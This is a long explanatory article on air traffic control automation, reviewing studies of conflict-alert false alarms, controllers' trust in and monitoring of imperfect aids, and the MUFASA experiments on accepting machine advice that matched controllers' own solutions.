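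| Only 1 pair in 1,000 is in conflict | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |

Halving the false alarm rate helps much more, but it usually means missing some conflicts. Designers choose settings that produce many alerts because a missed conflict can end in a collision, while a false alert takes up a few seconds of attention.

The useful share of alerts falls further as controllers get better at finding conflicts early. Suppose the controller has already planned solutions for eight of the ten conflicts without entering them in the computer. If the software is equally likely to detect each conflict, about 7.6 of its 9.5 real alerts are for conflicts the controller has already planned for. Only 1.9 of some 29 alerts are then useful, or one in fifteen.

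Designers can also change the look-ahead time. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a study for the FAA, describes two aircraft flying towards the same point from opposite directions. One is due to turn away in 12 seconds, but the alert software has no access to its flight plan, so it raises an alert. If the software waited, it would detect the turn and not raise an alert. But if the aircraft did not turn, waiting would use up time the controller needed to prevent a loss of separation. A longer look-ahead therefore produces more false alerts because they come too early, while a shorter one produces more true alerts that come too late.

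### Alerts that followed the controller's action

The FAA study covered conflict alerts, the American counterpart of Europe's short-term conflict alert (STCA), and warnings that an aircraft is too low. The FAA commissioned it after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, in which controllers seemed to have missed an alert or failed to respond properly.

Allendoerfer and colleagues collected computer data from 5 en-route centres and 17 facilities that handle traffic around airports. They chose the sectors and hours with the most alerts at each one, plus a few others that looked interesting. They then listened to radio and telephone recordings from five minutes before each alert to five minutes after it, to find out whether a controller had done anything about the aircraft. They could do this for 607 conflict alerts.

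| Conflict alerts | En route | Around airports |
|---|---|---|
| Number with usable recordings | 231 | 376 |
| No response from the controller | 62% | 44% |
| Estimated to be of no use to the controller | up to 87% | up to 81% |

None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample led to a recorded loss of separation, including those that got no response. Many involved military, training or helicopter flights whose movements controllers had arranged beforehand. Almost a third of the en-route alerts lasted only one radar update, 12 seconds or less, which is too short for an instruction to take effect.

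Controllers had responded before the alert for 67% of the 394 aircraft that received a response. The estimates in the last row of the table count these late alerts as useless, along with the ones that got no response. That is a little harsh, since a late alert can still confirm that there was a problem. But it can also interrupt the controller while they are giving the instruction that solves it.

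When the alert did come first, controllers mostly told the pilots about the other aircraft rather than instructing them to change course, height or speed. When they did give such an instruction, the median delay before they began the first one was 88 seconds, compared with the 12 to 18 seconds that controllers took with a prototype resolution tool in American simulations. Allendoerfer and colleagues think that controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed. Some of the later instructions may also have been routine and unrelated to the alert.

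These figures come from the sectors and hours with the most alerts, so they may not hold for a quieter shift. The recordings also don't show what a controller was thinking. The researchers counted an alert as a nuisance if it got no response and nothing went wrong, but the controller may have assessed it and decided to do nothing, or may never have noticed it.

Allendoerfer and colleagues cite research in other fields suggesting that people do better without an automated aid that is less than 70% reliable. They conclude that the alerts would have to improve dramatically before anyone could claim they significantly help controllers keep aircraft safe. That conclusion depends on how reliability is measured, because the software in the invented example classifies 98% of pairs correctly although only a third of its alerts are real. A safety net that is useless on most days can also be worth having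 for the one conflict a controller has missed, provided the controller still reacts to its alert.

### Whether false alerts make controllers ignore true ones

People who have had many false alarms may respond late to a true one, or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Evidence for it comes from several other fields, including hospitals, where alarms are often false. In one study that Allendoerfer and colleagues cite, anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of the alarms in operating theatres.

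Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested whether controllers learn to ignore alerts when many are false. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and recorded whether each alert was true, whether and how soon an aircraft changed its path in response, and whether the aircraft lost separation. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. They did not find that controllers at facilities with more false alerts missed more true ones or responded to them later, and losses of separation were no more common at those facilities. As in the FAA study, controllers had often acted before the alert.

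This is good evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect in everyday work, though five facilities are few for a comparison. False alerts might also have made controllers less responsive to a similar degree at all five, which comparing them would not reveal. The main difficulty is that controllers who find most conflicts themselves do not depend on the alert, so their behaviour is little guide to what happens when they have missed a conflict.

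Accident investigations deal with those cases. In 2006 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked the FAA to redesign its conflict and low-altitude alerts. It cited 11 investigations since 2002 in which controllers had not seen or heard an alert or had not acted on it properly. Allendoerfer and colleagues think that too many nuisance alerts may have contributed. An earlier investigation found that someone had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. The board investigated these cases because something had gone wrong, so they show that controllers sometimes ignore true alerts, but not how often. The radar study does not contradict this.

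False alerts can be far more common than in the American samples. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts issued over 11 months by a system covering upper airspace in West Africa. Experts judged all but two false, so controllers there had almost no opportunity to learn what a real one looked like.

### How controllers learn what to trust

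Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants, rather than its average reliability. URET's alerts were less reliable in sectors with many climbing aircraft, so a controller who paid little attention to every alert might be about right in those sectors but too dismissive where most traffic flew level.

Controllers describe making such distinctions. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed work in two British operations rooms and in simulator training, and talked with 12 controllers for about an hour each. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed "were never conflicts", and that controllers had to become good at weeding them out. Another considered 90% of what a tool did "spot on" but had learned to be careful in situations where the tool had caught them out before.

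The two may have been talking about different tools, but both remarks could be true of the same one. In the invented example, most of the software's alerts are false even though it judges nearly every pair correctly. Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" for controllers' knowledge of where a tool is more or less dependable. They argue that an imperfect tool can be useful if its users know where it is weak.

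Their interviews agree with the American field studies that experienced controllers choose which alerts to act on, and help to explain why false alerts need not cause a general loss of attention. But these are controllers' impressions of their own judgement, and nobody checked them against a record of the alerts. Such a check matters because controllers remember when a tool caught their mistakes, but can't report true warnings that they dismissed and never thought about again.

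Trust between controllers grows differently, through working together. British controllers work in a "watch", a group that follows the same shift pattern and includes assistants and engineers, and its members get to know one another's skills. When a flight passes from one sector to the next, the two controllers agree on its heading and level, and a controller who then delivers it differently has done the job badly. The receiving controller finds out within minutes whether a colleague has kept to the agreement. Controllers also see how others use the equipment and which levels and short cuts they choose, and ask them why.

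Controllers get much poorer feedback from conflict alerts. A controller who acts on an alert rarely finds out whether the aircraft would have lost separation otherwise. A controller who ignores one nearly always sees the aircraft pass safely, which makes the next alert easier to ignore. Colleagues can teach each other a tool's weak spots, but they can also pass on bad habits. Procter and Rouncefield found that watches differ in how they use the same equipment, and Bolic and Hansen had earlier found the same among American teams.

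One remedy is to let controllers compare a tool's advice with their own decisions before they depend on it. The National Research Council described an American system that advised controllers on the order and spacing of arriving aircraft. It first ran alongside real traffic without affecting it, so controllers could compare its advice with the clearances they would have given and work out the reasons for any difference. Their confidence rose further after they used it with live traffic and saw the flow improve by 13%.

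### When ignoring an alert is sensible

Ignoring an alert is rational when the controller has a reason that applies to that pair of aircraft and is still true. For example, the controller may have just turned one of them, or one pilot may have the other aircraft in sight and have agreed to stay clear of it. Ignoring an alert only because most alerts are false is dangerous. In the invented example, a controller who ignored every alert would be right two times out of three but would miss every conflict the software caught.

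A controller's good reason for dismissing an alert can also stop applying. In the earlier example, the controller turned A behind B and meant to send it back to its route after four minutes. The alert about A and C is false as long as the controller remembers to do so. If a call from another aircraft interrupts and A stays on its heading, the alert becomes true. The display may not change when this happens, and the controller has already dismissed the alert.

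As a remedy, Allendoerfer and colleagues propose letting controllers snooze alerts. A snoozed alert would return if the aircraft were still in conflict 20 seconds later, or if the predicted loss of separation had come closer, for example from 75 seconds away to 45. Controllers could not snooze an alert that was already that urgent when it first appeared. Displays could also make alerts more conspicuous as the time runs down.

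Existing systems let controllers silence an alert, but the alert may not come back when they need it. Controllers and supervisors also worry about who will be blamed if aircraft lose separation after someone has silenced the warning. A snooze function would bring the alert back and might ease the worry about blame. Controllers would still have to make an entry for each alert, though, and since so many alerts disappear within seconds, they may find it easier to wait.

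## Monitoring experiments: what controllers miss when a usually reliable aid fails

Controllers who find most conflicts themselves are little affected when an alert is wrong. But if software does the detecting and the controller only monitors it, a conflict the software misses may go unnoticed. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) explains why designers still want a person monitoring: nobody can foresee every situation in which automation will be used, so a human has to step in when it fails. In 1997, most of the evidence on how well people do this came from airliner cockpits and, to a lesser extent, factories. Experiments with controllers, and with students trained on a simplified version of the job, provide more direct evidence.

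### Controlling traffic or only watching it

In the 1990s American planners proposed Free Flight, under which pilots would choose their own paths and eventually keep themselves apart from other aircraft, and controllers would become monitors. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman compared active control with monitoring in a simulator and published the results in 2001. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a set of reading notes from 2026, describes the study in detail.

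Certified controllers (14 or 18, as accounts differ) both controlled and monitored traffic, with an average of 11 or 17 aircraft in each role. The traffic was the same in both roles, but the researchers rotated the sector and its routes and changed the call signs, so that no conflict was easier in one role than in the other. When controlling, participants had to find potential conflicts and issue clearances to solve them, but when monitoring, they only clicked a button to report them.

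On average, the controllers detected a potential conflict 251 seconds ahead when controlling and 197 seconds ahead when monitoring. Monitoring delayed detection only in heavy traffic, by almost two minutes. For the two crossing jets in the earlier example, waiting until two minutes before the collision instead of turning at four raises the turn needed from 14 degrees to 27.

However, monitors did not miss significantly more conflicts. Misses depended on traffic level and event type. Participants missed 15% of potential conflicts in lighter traffic and 65% in heavier traffic. Eleven aircraft make 55 possible pairs and seventeen make 136, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of aircraft. The airspace was also unfamiliar and had no fixed routes, so controllers could not use what they knew about where conflicts usually occur. Some of the disadvantage of monitoring might disappear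 with experience of such airspace.

Participants remembered 17% of aircraft altitudes after controlling traffic and 6% after monitoring it, a statistically marginal difference. Their memory for positions on the map was poor in both roles. Monitoring did not reduce their workload. Metzger and Parasuraman suggested that active controllers could keep track of the traffic more easily but also had to solve conflicts, so the two effects cancelled out.

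The FAA had made a similar comparison two years earlier. In *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, Willems and Truitt (1999) had controllers from several centres complete four half-hour runs in a fictional sector. They measured situation awareness, meaning a controller's grasp of where the traffic is and what it will do next, by how quickly controllers answered questions about it. Controllers answered more slowly when monitoring than when controlling. Heavier traffic sharply reduced their awareness while they were monitoring but made no difference while they were controlling.

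These controllers reported a lower workload as monitors. They also thought they were as aware of the traffic as before, so they would have reassured a supervisor who asked whether they were keeping up.

In both experiments, monitoring did the most harm in heavy traffic, the condition planners want automation to handle. But the controllers were monitoring pilots who maintained their own separation from other aircraft. People may monitor a machine differently, which neither experiment tested.

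### An aid that misses a conflict

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested a conflict detection aid, again with experienced controllers in simulated Free Flight. In one experiment, a reliable aid improved controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the other, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better manually than with it.

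Controllers did worse on that conflict with the aid than without it. If the aid had simply been no help, they should have done equally well, so having it had changed how they worked. An imperfect aid can still be better than none overall. Suppose controllers find 85% of conflicts by hand, as they did in the lighter traffic of the 2001 experiment. Suppose an aid catches 95%, and controllers act on every conflict it shows them but find only 40% of the ones it misses. Together they catch 95 + 0.4 × 5 = 97 conflicts in 100, compared with 85 by hand. If controllers kept searching as carefully as before, the total would rise to 99. With these invented figures, controllers would do better without the aid only if it caught fewer than 75% of conflicts.

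Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found a similar pattern in mixed traffic, where some aircraft manoeuvred freely and were no longer the controller's responsibility. Controllers with a reliable aid found conflicts sooner and more often than they did by hand, and their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. They tended to do worse with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms, though this difference too was marginal. This would make sense, because a false alarm at least directs the controller to a pair of aircraft, where the controller can see the mistake. The controllers did notice that something was wrong, since those with the imperfect aid felt more confident about working without it.

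The amount of automation seems to matter as well. General Aviation News (2009) reported an experiment in which Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple simulator with four levels of automation. After the automation failed, those who had used more of it were less able to detect impending collisions.

An older FAA experiment had a different result. In Thackray and Touchstone (1989), *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, 40 students watched 16 aircraft for two hours and were asked to report any two at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half the students had an aid that pointed out these conflicts, but it missed one early in the session and one near the end. Each group of 20 students therefore had 40 chances to detect the conflicts the aid missed. The students with the aid detected 35, and those without it detected 36.

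The aid made a clear difference only to how quickly students noticed the early conflict, which took 28 seconds with the aid and 14 without it. By the end of the session the times were nearly equal, at 26 and 24 seconds, mainly because the students without the aid had become slower.

The task may have been too easy for the aid's users to show a larger effect. The researchers had told them that the aid would miss a few conflicts and that finding these was an important part of the job. There were only two flight paths, each conflict stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, and the students had no pilots to talk to. According to a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate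 it. The slow response to the early miss may also matter more than the similar totals, since a controller with a very reliable aid might work for years before it first fails.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have varied which part of the automation fails. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people a simulated conflict detection task with one or both of two aids. One aid highlighted conflicts and near-misses but left the person to solve the conflicts, while the other solved conflicts itself. The automation failed once for each participant.

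| Aids provided | What failed | Share of participants who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Solver only | Solver | (baseline) |
| Highlighting and solver | Solver only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and solver | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting still worked, it helped people notice the solver's failure to act almost 24 seconds faster than people who had only the solver. When the highlighting failed, many more people missed the conflict, including those who had been solving every conflict themselves. This complicates the common advice to automate detection and leave decisions to the controller.

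Another experiment from the same university seems at first to show the opposite. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 102 students an aid that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same level on converging paths, and another 102 an aid that resolved conflicts automatically. Over three half-hour runs, both aids handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and failed on the same six. Students with the highlighting aid resolved the missed conflicts faster than those with the automatic one.

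One possible reason is that people learn to search for conflicts themselves when an aid fails six times in an hour and a half, whereas a single failure takes them by surprise. The result also concerns speed, while the largest effect in the table concerns missed conflicts. If people do learn from repeated failures in this way, Bowden's experiment is the better guide to an aid that almost never fails.

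Griffiths and colleagues also paused the simulation every three minutes to ask students how they felt. Students dealt with fewer of the conflicts the aid missed when they were busier or more tired than usual for them, and with more when their trust in the aid was above their own average. The group's previous study, however, had linked rising trust to slower responses, so there is little firm evidence for software that adjusts the level of automation to a controller's reported trust.

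Brain measures have settled little so far. Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 20 professional controllers in Toulouse for *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, and could use the data from 17. The controllers handled dense traffic for eight minutes with advanced tools, including a solver that made slight changes to aircraft speeds. They then worked for eight minutes with ordinary equipment, and for another eight with the advanced tools restored but malfunctioning. The faulty solver flagged aircraft as managed when it had done nothing about their conflict.

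Neither performance nor the brain-based measure differed significantly between the phases. The faults could still have done harm, because the performance score did not count the conflicts that controllers found or missed. It divided an expert's rating by the controller's own rating and by the time taken to answer a pop-up question, so a lower self-rating raised the score. All the controllers also met the faults last, after 16 minutes of practice with the traffic.

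Eye-tracking researchers are trying to detect lapses in attention before they cause a miss. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues looked for separate signs of disengagement and declining vigilance in people monitoring an autopilot (*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, 2026). Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues studied novices working at a simulated radar display without an automated aid (*Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, 2025).

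None of these experiments tested a machine-learned conflict aid. The researchers chose in advance which conflicts the automation would get wrong, which made comparisons fair but didn't test whether an AI system's errors would be harder to anticipate. Bowden's result is still a reasonable warning about an AI aid that is usually right but sometimes gives no alert.

### Looking less, knowing less or leaving the search to the aid

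A controller with an aid might miss a conflict because they look at the traffic less. They might look as often but have a weaker mental picture of it. Or they might look and know roughly where the aircraft are, but no longer compare them to find conflicts because the aid does that.

The best evidence that controllers look at the radar less when they have more automation comes from another FAA simulation. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, tested 16 controllers with paper strips, with electronic strips that indicated conflicts, and with a full conflict probe. Each worked both as the radar controller, who talks to pilots, and as the data controller, who assists. With more automation, data controllers looked less at the radar display and more at the tool, but they shifted back toward the radar when traffic increased.

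Situation awareness generally fell as automation increased, though on some measures it was lowest with the partial version. Workload rose. Controllers trusted the tool more with more automation and less with more traffic. When expert observers saw a difference in the controllers' performance, they judged it better with more automation. An observer could therefore have approved of the tool while the controllers were losing the situation awareness they would need if it failed.

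Controllers can become less aware of the traffic without looking at it less. In Willems and Truitt's comparison, the number and length of controllers' glances stayed about the same when they became monitors, although the order in which they looked at things changed. They were still less aware of the traffic and placed fewer aircraft correctly from memory. Working out a clearance and hearing the pilot read it back probably helps a controller remember an aircraft, and a monitor does neither. Sethumadhavan's thesis, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, also treats loss of awareness as the main suspected cause of poor performance after automation fails.

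Thackray and Touchstone's students had to find conflicts and also spot an occasional fault in which three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. The aid did not point out these faults, yet students with the aid found them as quickly as students without it, so they were evidently scanning the display just as much. They still took twice as long to notice the early conflict that the aid missed. Three Xs stand out in a column of numbers, but noticing that two altitudes are equal requires comparing them, and the students with the aid seem to have left that comparison to it.

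Bowden's result also fits this explanation. Participants with highlighting alone did worst, even though they still solved every conflict by hand. If people missed conflicts mainly because they were less involved, this group should have done best. Bowden and colleagues conclude that participants relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention.

Eye-tracking alone cannot show whether a controller has noticed a warning, because people sometimes look straight at something without taking it in. In *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, Li and Li used gaze data and machine learning in a simulated control tower with digital displays to tell apart controllers who never looked at a warning, those who looked but failed to see it, and those who saw it but misunderstood it. Each problem needs a different remedy. Moving the tool's information onto the radar display would help a controller who looks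 away, but not one who watches the radar and waits for a highlight.

### When less checking is sensible

Researchers often call the failure to catch an aid's mistakes complacency, which means checking automation less than its real error rate warrants. By that definition, to show that a controller who missed a conflict was complacent, researchers must also establish how much checking would have been worthwhile.

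If an aid misses one conflict in 100 and a sector has ten conflicts a day, a controller who searches all the traffic again will find a missed conflict about once every ten days. It might be more useful to listen for pilots who read back the wrong level, or to watch climbing aircraft, whose paths the aid predicts badly. Even a controller who divides attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the aid fails. Metzger and Parasuraman's comparison with manual work shows that relying on the aid had a drawback, but not that the controllers were wrong to rely on it.

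This objection is fair, but it does not justify giving up checks altogether. A collision is so much worse than a wrong readback caught a few seconds late that even a very reliable aid deserves some checking. The objection also depends on the aid's error rate, which controllers rarely know. If an aid has caught 20 conflicts out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in seven, at 95% confidence. It would have to catch about 300 in a row to bring that limit down to one in 100, so a good week gives a controller far too little evidence to stop checking.

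To separate sensible reliance from complacency, experiments could record how often people check different parts of the traffic and compare this with where the aid fails, since a count of missed conflicts cannot distinguish the two.

### Noticing a wrong manoeuvre without a plan to compare it with

In an earlier example, the controller planned to turn A behind B and the software proposed climbing B instead. Suppose a third aircraft, C, is about to cross B's track 1,000 feet above it, so the climb is a mistake. A controller who has already ruled out the climb because of C knows at once what is wrong with the proposal.

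A controller who is only monitoring sees B begin to climb. This looks normal because aircraft often climb, and the climb solves the conflict with A. To find the mistake, the controller has to notice C and predict its position, which is the search the automation was supposed to take over. Strategic conformance, the match between the software's solution and the controller's own, means little when the controller has no solution in mind. Monitors' slower answers and poorer recall make this account plausible, though these experiments did not test it directly.

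It is even harder to notice that an aid has missed a conflict, because nothing on the display changes. Two aircraft without a highlight may be safe, or the aid may have overlooked them. The faulty solver in Toulouse was more misleading than a missing highlight, since it marked the conflict as being dealt with. The error would have been slow to show on the radar, because a slight change of speed takes several minutes to make a visible difference to an aircraft's position.

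A monitor who does become suspicious still has to decide when to act. Stepping in early means overruling a system that is usually right, on little evidence, but waiting for better evidence uses up the time in which a gentle manoeuvre would still work. Dekker and Woods explored this dilemma in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* with working controllers, pilots and dispatchers, whom they had briefed on the rules of a future system in which controllers would manage only the exceptions.

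Controllers could be asked to choose their own solution before seeing the software's proposal. They would then have something to compare it with, but they would already have done most of the work, and in heavy traffic they might not have time.

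## Controllers shown their own past solutions as machine advice

Controllers can check a proposal quickly if it matches the solution they already have in mind. Software that solved conflicts the way each controller does might save time and meet less resistance than URET and CORA did. A European research project called MUFASA tested this idea by simulating such software. The researchers recorded controllers solving conflicts, later showed them some of their own solutions as a machine's advice, and counted how many they accepted.

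### Matching the solution and guessing the reasons

Westin worked on the project with Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn. It tested strategic conformance, which is how closely an advisor's solution and apparent reasoning match the individual controller's own. Controllers can solve even a simple conflict in different ways. If two aircraft of the same type cross at a right angle at the same speed, the controller can turn A behind B, turn B behind A, turn one in front of the other, or turn both slightly.

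Under ICAO's right-of-way rule, the aircraft that has the other on its right gives way. Controllers often ignore this rule and send either aircraft behind the other, because the pair then needs less monitoring. Other controllers prefer to turn both aircraft a little, which shares the delay more fairly. An algorithm could rank any of these solutions first, depending on how its designers weighted fuel, distance and the size of the turn.

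Controllers have to infer the software's reasons, much as they do a colleague's. MUFASA's researchers relied on this when they matched the advice to each controller's own past solutions, expecting that a controller who saw a familiar solution would assume the reasons were familiar too. Westin later recommended measuring whether controllers understand such advice better, since the experiments had not shown that they do.

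### How the researchers disguised the recordings

Westin took the method from an experiment by Fuld and colleagues, in which operators watched disguised recordings of their own work. The operators tended to blame the automation for faults that were their own.

MUFASA's main experiment took four weeks. In the first week, each controller worked through 16 two-minute scenarios, each with one conflict that the researchers had designed. The researchers made these from four original scenarios by rotating each one to create four versions and renaming the points where aircraft entered and left the sector, so the controllers solved every conflict four times without knowing it. Other aircraft kept them busy and drew attention away from the pair in conflict. All the traffic stayed at 29,000 feet, so controllers could only turn aircraft or change their speed.

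Over the next two weeks, the researchers described each solution by which aircraft the controller had moved, whether its heading, speed or both had changed, and in which direction. They then prepared advice for each controller. Half of the advice repeated the controller's own successful solution to the same scenario. The other half came from a colleague whose solution also worked but was different, for example because it turned the other aircraft.

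In the last week, the same controllers handled the same traffic with what they believed was an automated aid. A beep announced each proposal, and the new heading or speed appeared on the display around the aircraft. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject the proposal, and they rated their agreement with it from 1 to 100 after the scenario. The researchers asked everyone who had finished not to discuss the experiment with colleagues. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

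This method avoids a limitation of CORA, whose designers could aim only for solutions that most controllers would like. A recorded solution matches what a particular controller did on at least one occasion. Using recordings also spared the researchers from modeling each controller's decisions in software, which others later attempted with machine learning.

### What the 16 controllers accepted

The participants came from the control centre at Shannon in Ireland. Twelve worked en-route traffic, three were near the end of their en-route training, and one worked in a tower. Each received 32 pieces of advice, for a total of 512. The easier scenarios had three to eight aircraft in the sector, and the harder ones had eight to fourteen.

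The researchers also varied the machine's authority. Under management by consent, a proposal lapsed if the controller didn't answer within 15 seconds, while under management by exception it went ahead. The two arrangements were identical until then, and controllers nearly always answered well before the time ran out. The researchers found no difference and merged the results, so the experiment gives little evidence about which arrangement is better.

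Whose solution it was made a clear difference:

| | Controller's own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average agreement (standardised) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) gave an early account of the same pattern in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*. They worried that the more authority automation has over decisions, the less readily people accept it, and thought that matching its strategy to the human's might help.

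Rejections explain about 0.4 seconds of the one-second gain in speed, because controllers took longer to reject advice than to accept it and rejected more of their colleagues' solutions than of their own. A second also matters little in the time budget, since it changes the distance between the aircraft by about 40 metres in the earlier example of a 15-degree turn.

Traffic affected acceptance about as much as the source of the solution did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in the harder scenarios and 57.0% in the easier ones. Westin and the other researchers first suspected that controllers under time pressure had not fully assessed the proposals. In the thesis's closing discussion, Westin leans towards the view that controllers did assess the advice, and had time to try alternatives in light traffic. The results fit either explanation, because every proposal was safe and accepting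 one without assessing it would have caused no harm.

The cause of the main result is also unclear. Controllers may have accepted their own solutions because these suited them personally, or because their own solutions were more often the popular ones. Suppose three-quarters of controllers solve a conflict one way and a quarter solve it another way, and each is shown their own solution and a colleague's opposite one. The popular solution is then the controller's own for three controllers in four, and a colleague's for only one in four.

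Now suppose personal style makes no difference at all, and everyone accepts the popular solution 80% of the time and the unusual one 50% of the time. Acceptance would be

- own solution: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%
- colleague's solution: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 50% = 57.5%

These invented figures come close to the real result while assuming no personal preference. The researchers could have avoided this problem by pairing controllers, so that each solution appeared equally often as someone's own and as a colleague's. Instead, a colleague's solution could come from anyone whose answer was different and workable. The experiment is good evidence that controllers accept some workable solutions more readily than others, but weaker evidence that advice has to fit the individual.

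### Why controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions

The controllers rejected 64 of the 256 proposals that repeated their own solutions. The researchers found this the most striking result of the experiment, and it led to three follow-up studies. (An article reprinted in the thesis gives an acceptance rate of 76.2% for these proposals, which would mean 61 rejections, but only 64 fits the total of 337 proposals accepted.)

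In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined whether controllers solve the same conflict differently from one time to the next, whether they object to advice because it comes from a machine, and whether the display had made the advice hard to understand. Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, nine of them trainees. The designed conflict was now a symmetrical right-angle crossing that favoured neither aircraft.

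#### Solving the same conflict differently

Controllers varied a great deal in how they solved conflicts. In one of the original scenarios, the 16 Irish controllers produced 32 different solutions in 63 recorded attempts, even when Westin ignored differences in the size of turns or speed changes. Only one controller solved that conflict in the same detailed way at least three times out of four.

This could easily explain the rejections. The advice repeated what a controller had done on one of four occasions, and the same controller might have done something else on the other three. The scenarios also kept running after controllers solved each conflict, so they saw how their solutions turned out and may have learned to avoid some of them. A more direct test would be to check whether the 64 rejections came mainly from controllers who had been inconsistent on the same conflict.

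Westin found that controllers were more consistent in broader choices, such as whether to send the first aircraft they moved in front of the other one or behind it. Westin counted a controller as consistent if they made the same choice in at least three of four attempts. Between 8 and 13 of the 16 Irish controllers met this standard in each conflict, for a total of 43 out of a possible 64 across the four conflicts.

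That standard is too easy to meet. Four choices between two options can turn out in 16 ways, and in 10 of these at least three choices are the same. Controllers who tossed a coin each time would therefore have been consistent in about 40 of 64 cases, only slightly fewer than the 43 Westin counted.

The results look better for which aircraft passed first, where Westin counted 51 cases out of 64. But in two of the four conflicts nearly everyone chose the same order, so software could have proposed that order without any data on a controller's personal style.

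The Swedish results are somewhat better evidence of personal styles. Four of the five experienced controllers consistently sent the aircraft they moved first behind the other, and the fifth consistently sent it in front. Six of the nine trainees were also consistent, three each way. The numbers are small, though, and if five people chose by coin toss, all five would appear consistent about one time in ten.

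Asking controllers what they prefer may not help much. In a questionnaire after the simulation, four of the 14 said they would turn one particular aircraft behind the other, and nobody suggested the reverse. Yet in the simulator, the reverse was the most common of the solutions that moved only one aircraft.

Controllers' inconsistency is the most likely reason for the rejections, and it also weakens the case for tailoring advice to each controller. Software cannot match a controller's preference about which way to turn an aircraft if the controller has no settled preference. Westin's results suggest that an advisor should at most try to match broad choices, such as whether to move one aircraft or both, and leave the details open.

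#### Advice from a person or a machine

People sometimes judge the same advice differently depending on who they think gave it. To test this, the researchers showed five experienced Swedish controllers advice in two sessions, telling them in one that an air traffic controller had made all the proposals and in the other that automation had. As before, the advice was really the controller's own usual solution or a colleague's.

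The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 proposals. The one they rejected was a controller's own solution labeled as coming from automation. With only one rejection, the experiment could not show whether the label or the match with the controller's own solution affected acceptance.

Two of the five controllers said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so acceptance is a poor measure of agreement, even under management by consent. One participant reported having "no reason to distrust" the suggestions. Controllers may find it easier to accept a safe proposal that is slightly worse than their own than to take the time to replace it.

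The controllers slightly preferred the human source when asked to compare the two directly. They thought its solutions were safer, more efficient and above all more like their own, although the solutions had been the same under both labels. This suggests that how similar an advisor's thinking seems to a controller depends partly on what the controller believes about the advisor. But two of the five controllers gave neutral answers throughout, so the preference came from three people.

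#### A display that showed more

The remaining follow-up was about the display, which in all these experiments showed controllers which manoeuvres would cause a new conflict. When a controller selected an aircraft, a coloured ring around it marked the headings that would be unsafe at its current speed. To check other speeds, the controller had to scroll through them one by one. A fuller version showed all speeds at once, as triangular danger areas whose shape also helped the controller tell which aircraft was causing each one.

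Nine trainees used both versions. They accepted 14 of the 18 proposals that matched their own usual solutions (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 from a colleague (66.7%). The difference was in the same direction as in the main experiment but was not statistically significant. Acceptance was the same with both displays, at 72.2%.

The trainees said the fuller display helped them understand why the system had suggested a solution, though they also found it more cluttered. It seems to have changed how some of them worked, as the group tended to use speed changes more often with it, mainly because of three trainees who liked them.

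This created a problem for the experiment because the researchers had recorded the trainees' own solutions on the simpler display, and a trainee who could now see good speed changes might no longer want to turn the aircraft. With the fuller display, the trainees agreed most with the colleague's solutions, though this difference was not significant either. If preferences depend on the display, an advisor that has learned a controller's habits could become out of date whenever the control centre changes its screens.

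Both displays showed the limits that any solution had to fit within, but neither explained why the system had chosen one safe manoeuvre over another, so the trainees still had to guess the reason.

### Advice before or after the controller has decided

In the experiment with human and machine labels, the researchers showed the advice 20 seconds into the scenario so that it would appear before any controller had solved the conflict. When the controllers had worked without help, they first acted on the conflict after an average of 53 seconds, and none acted before 32 seconds.

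Early advice is more useful in practice, but it makes acceptance harder to interpret, since controllers may accept it blindly. Westin cites other researchers who argue that an aid should give its advice after the person has decided, because the experimenter can then see whether the advice changes their mind. But the controller then has to question a decision they have already made.

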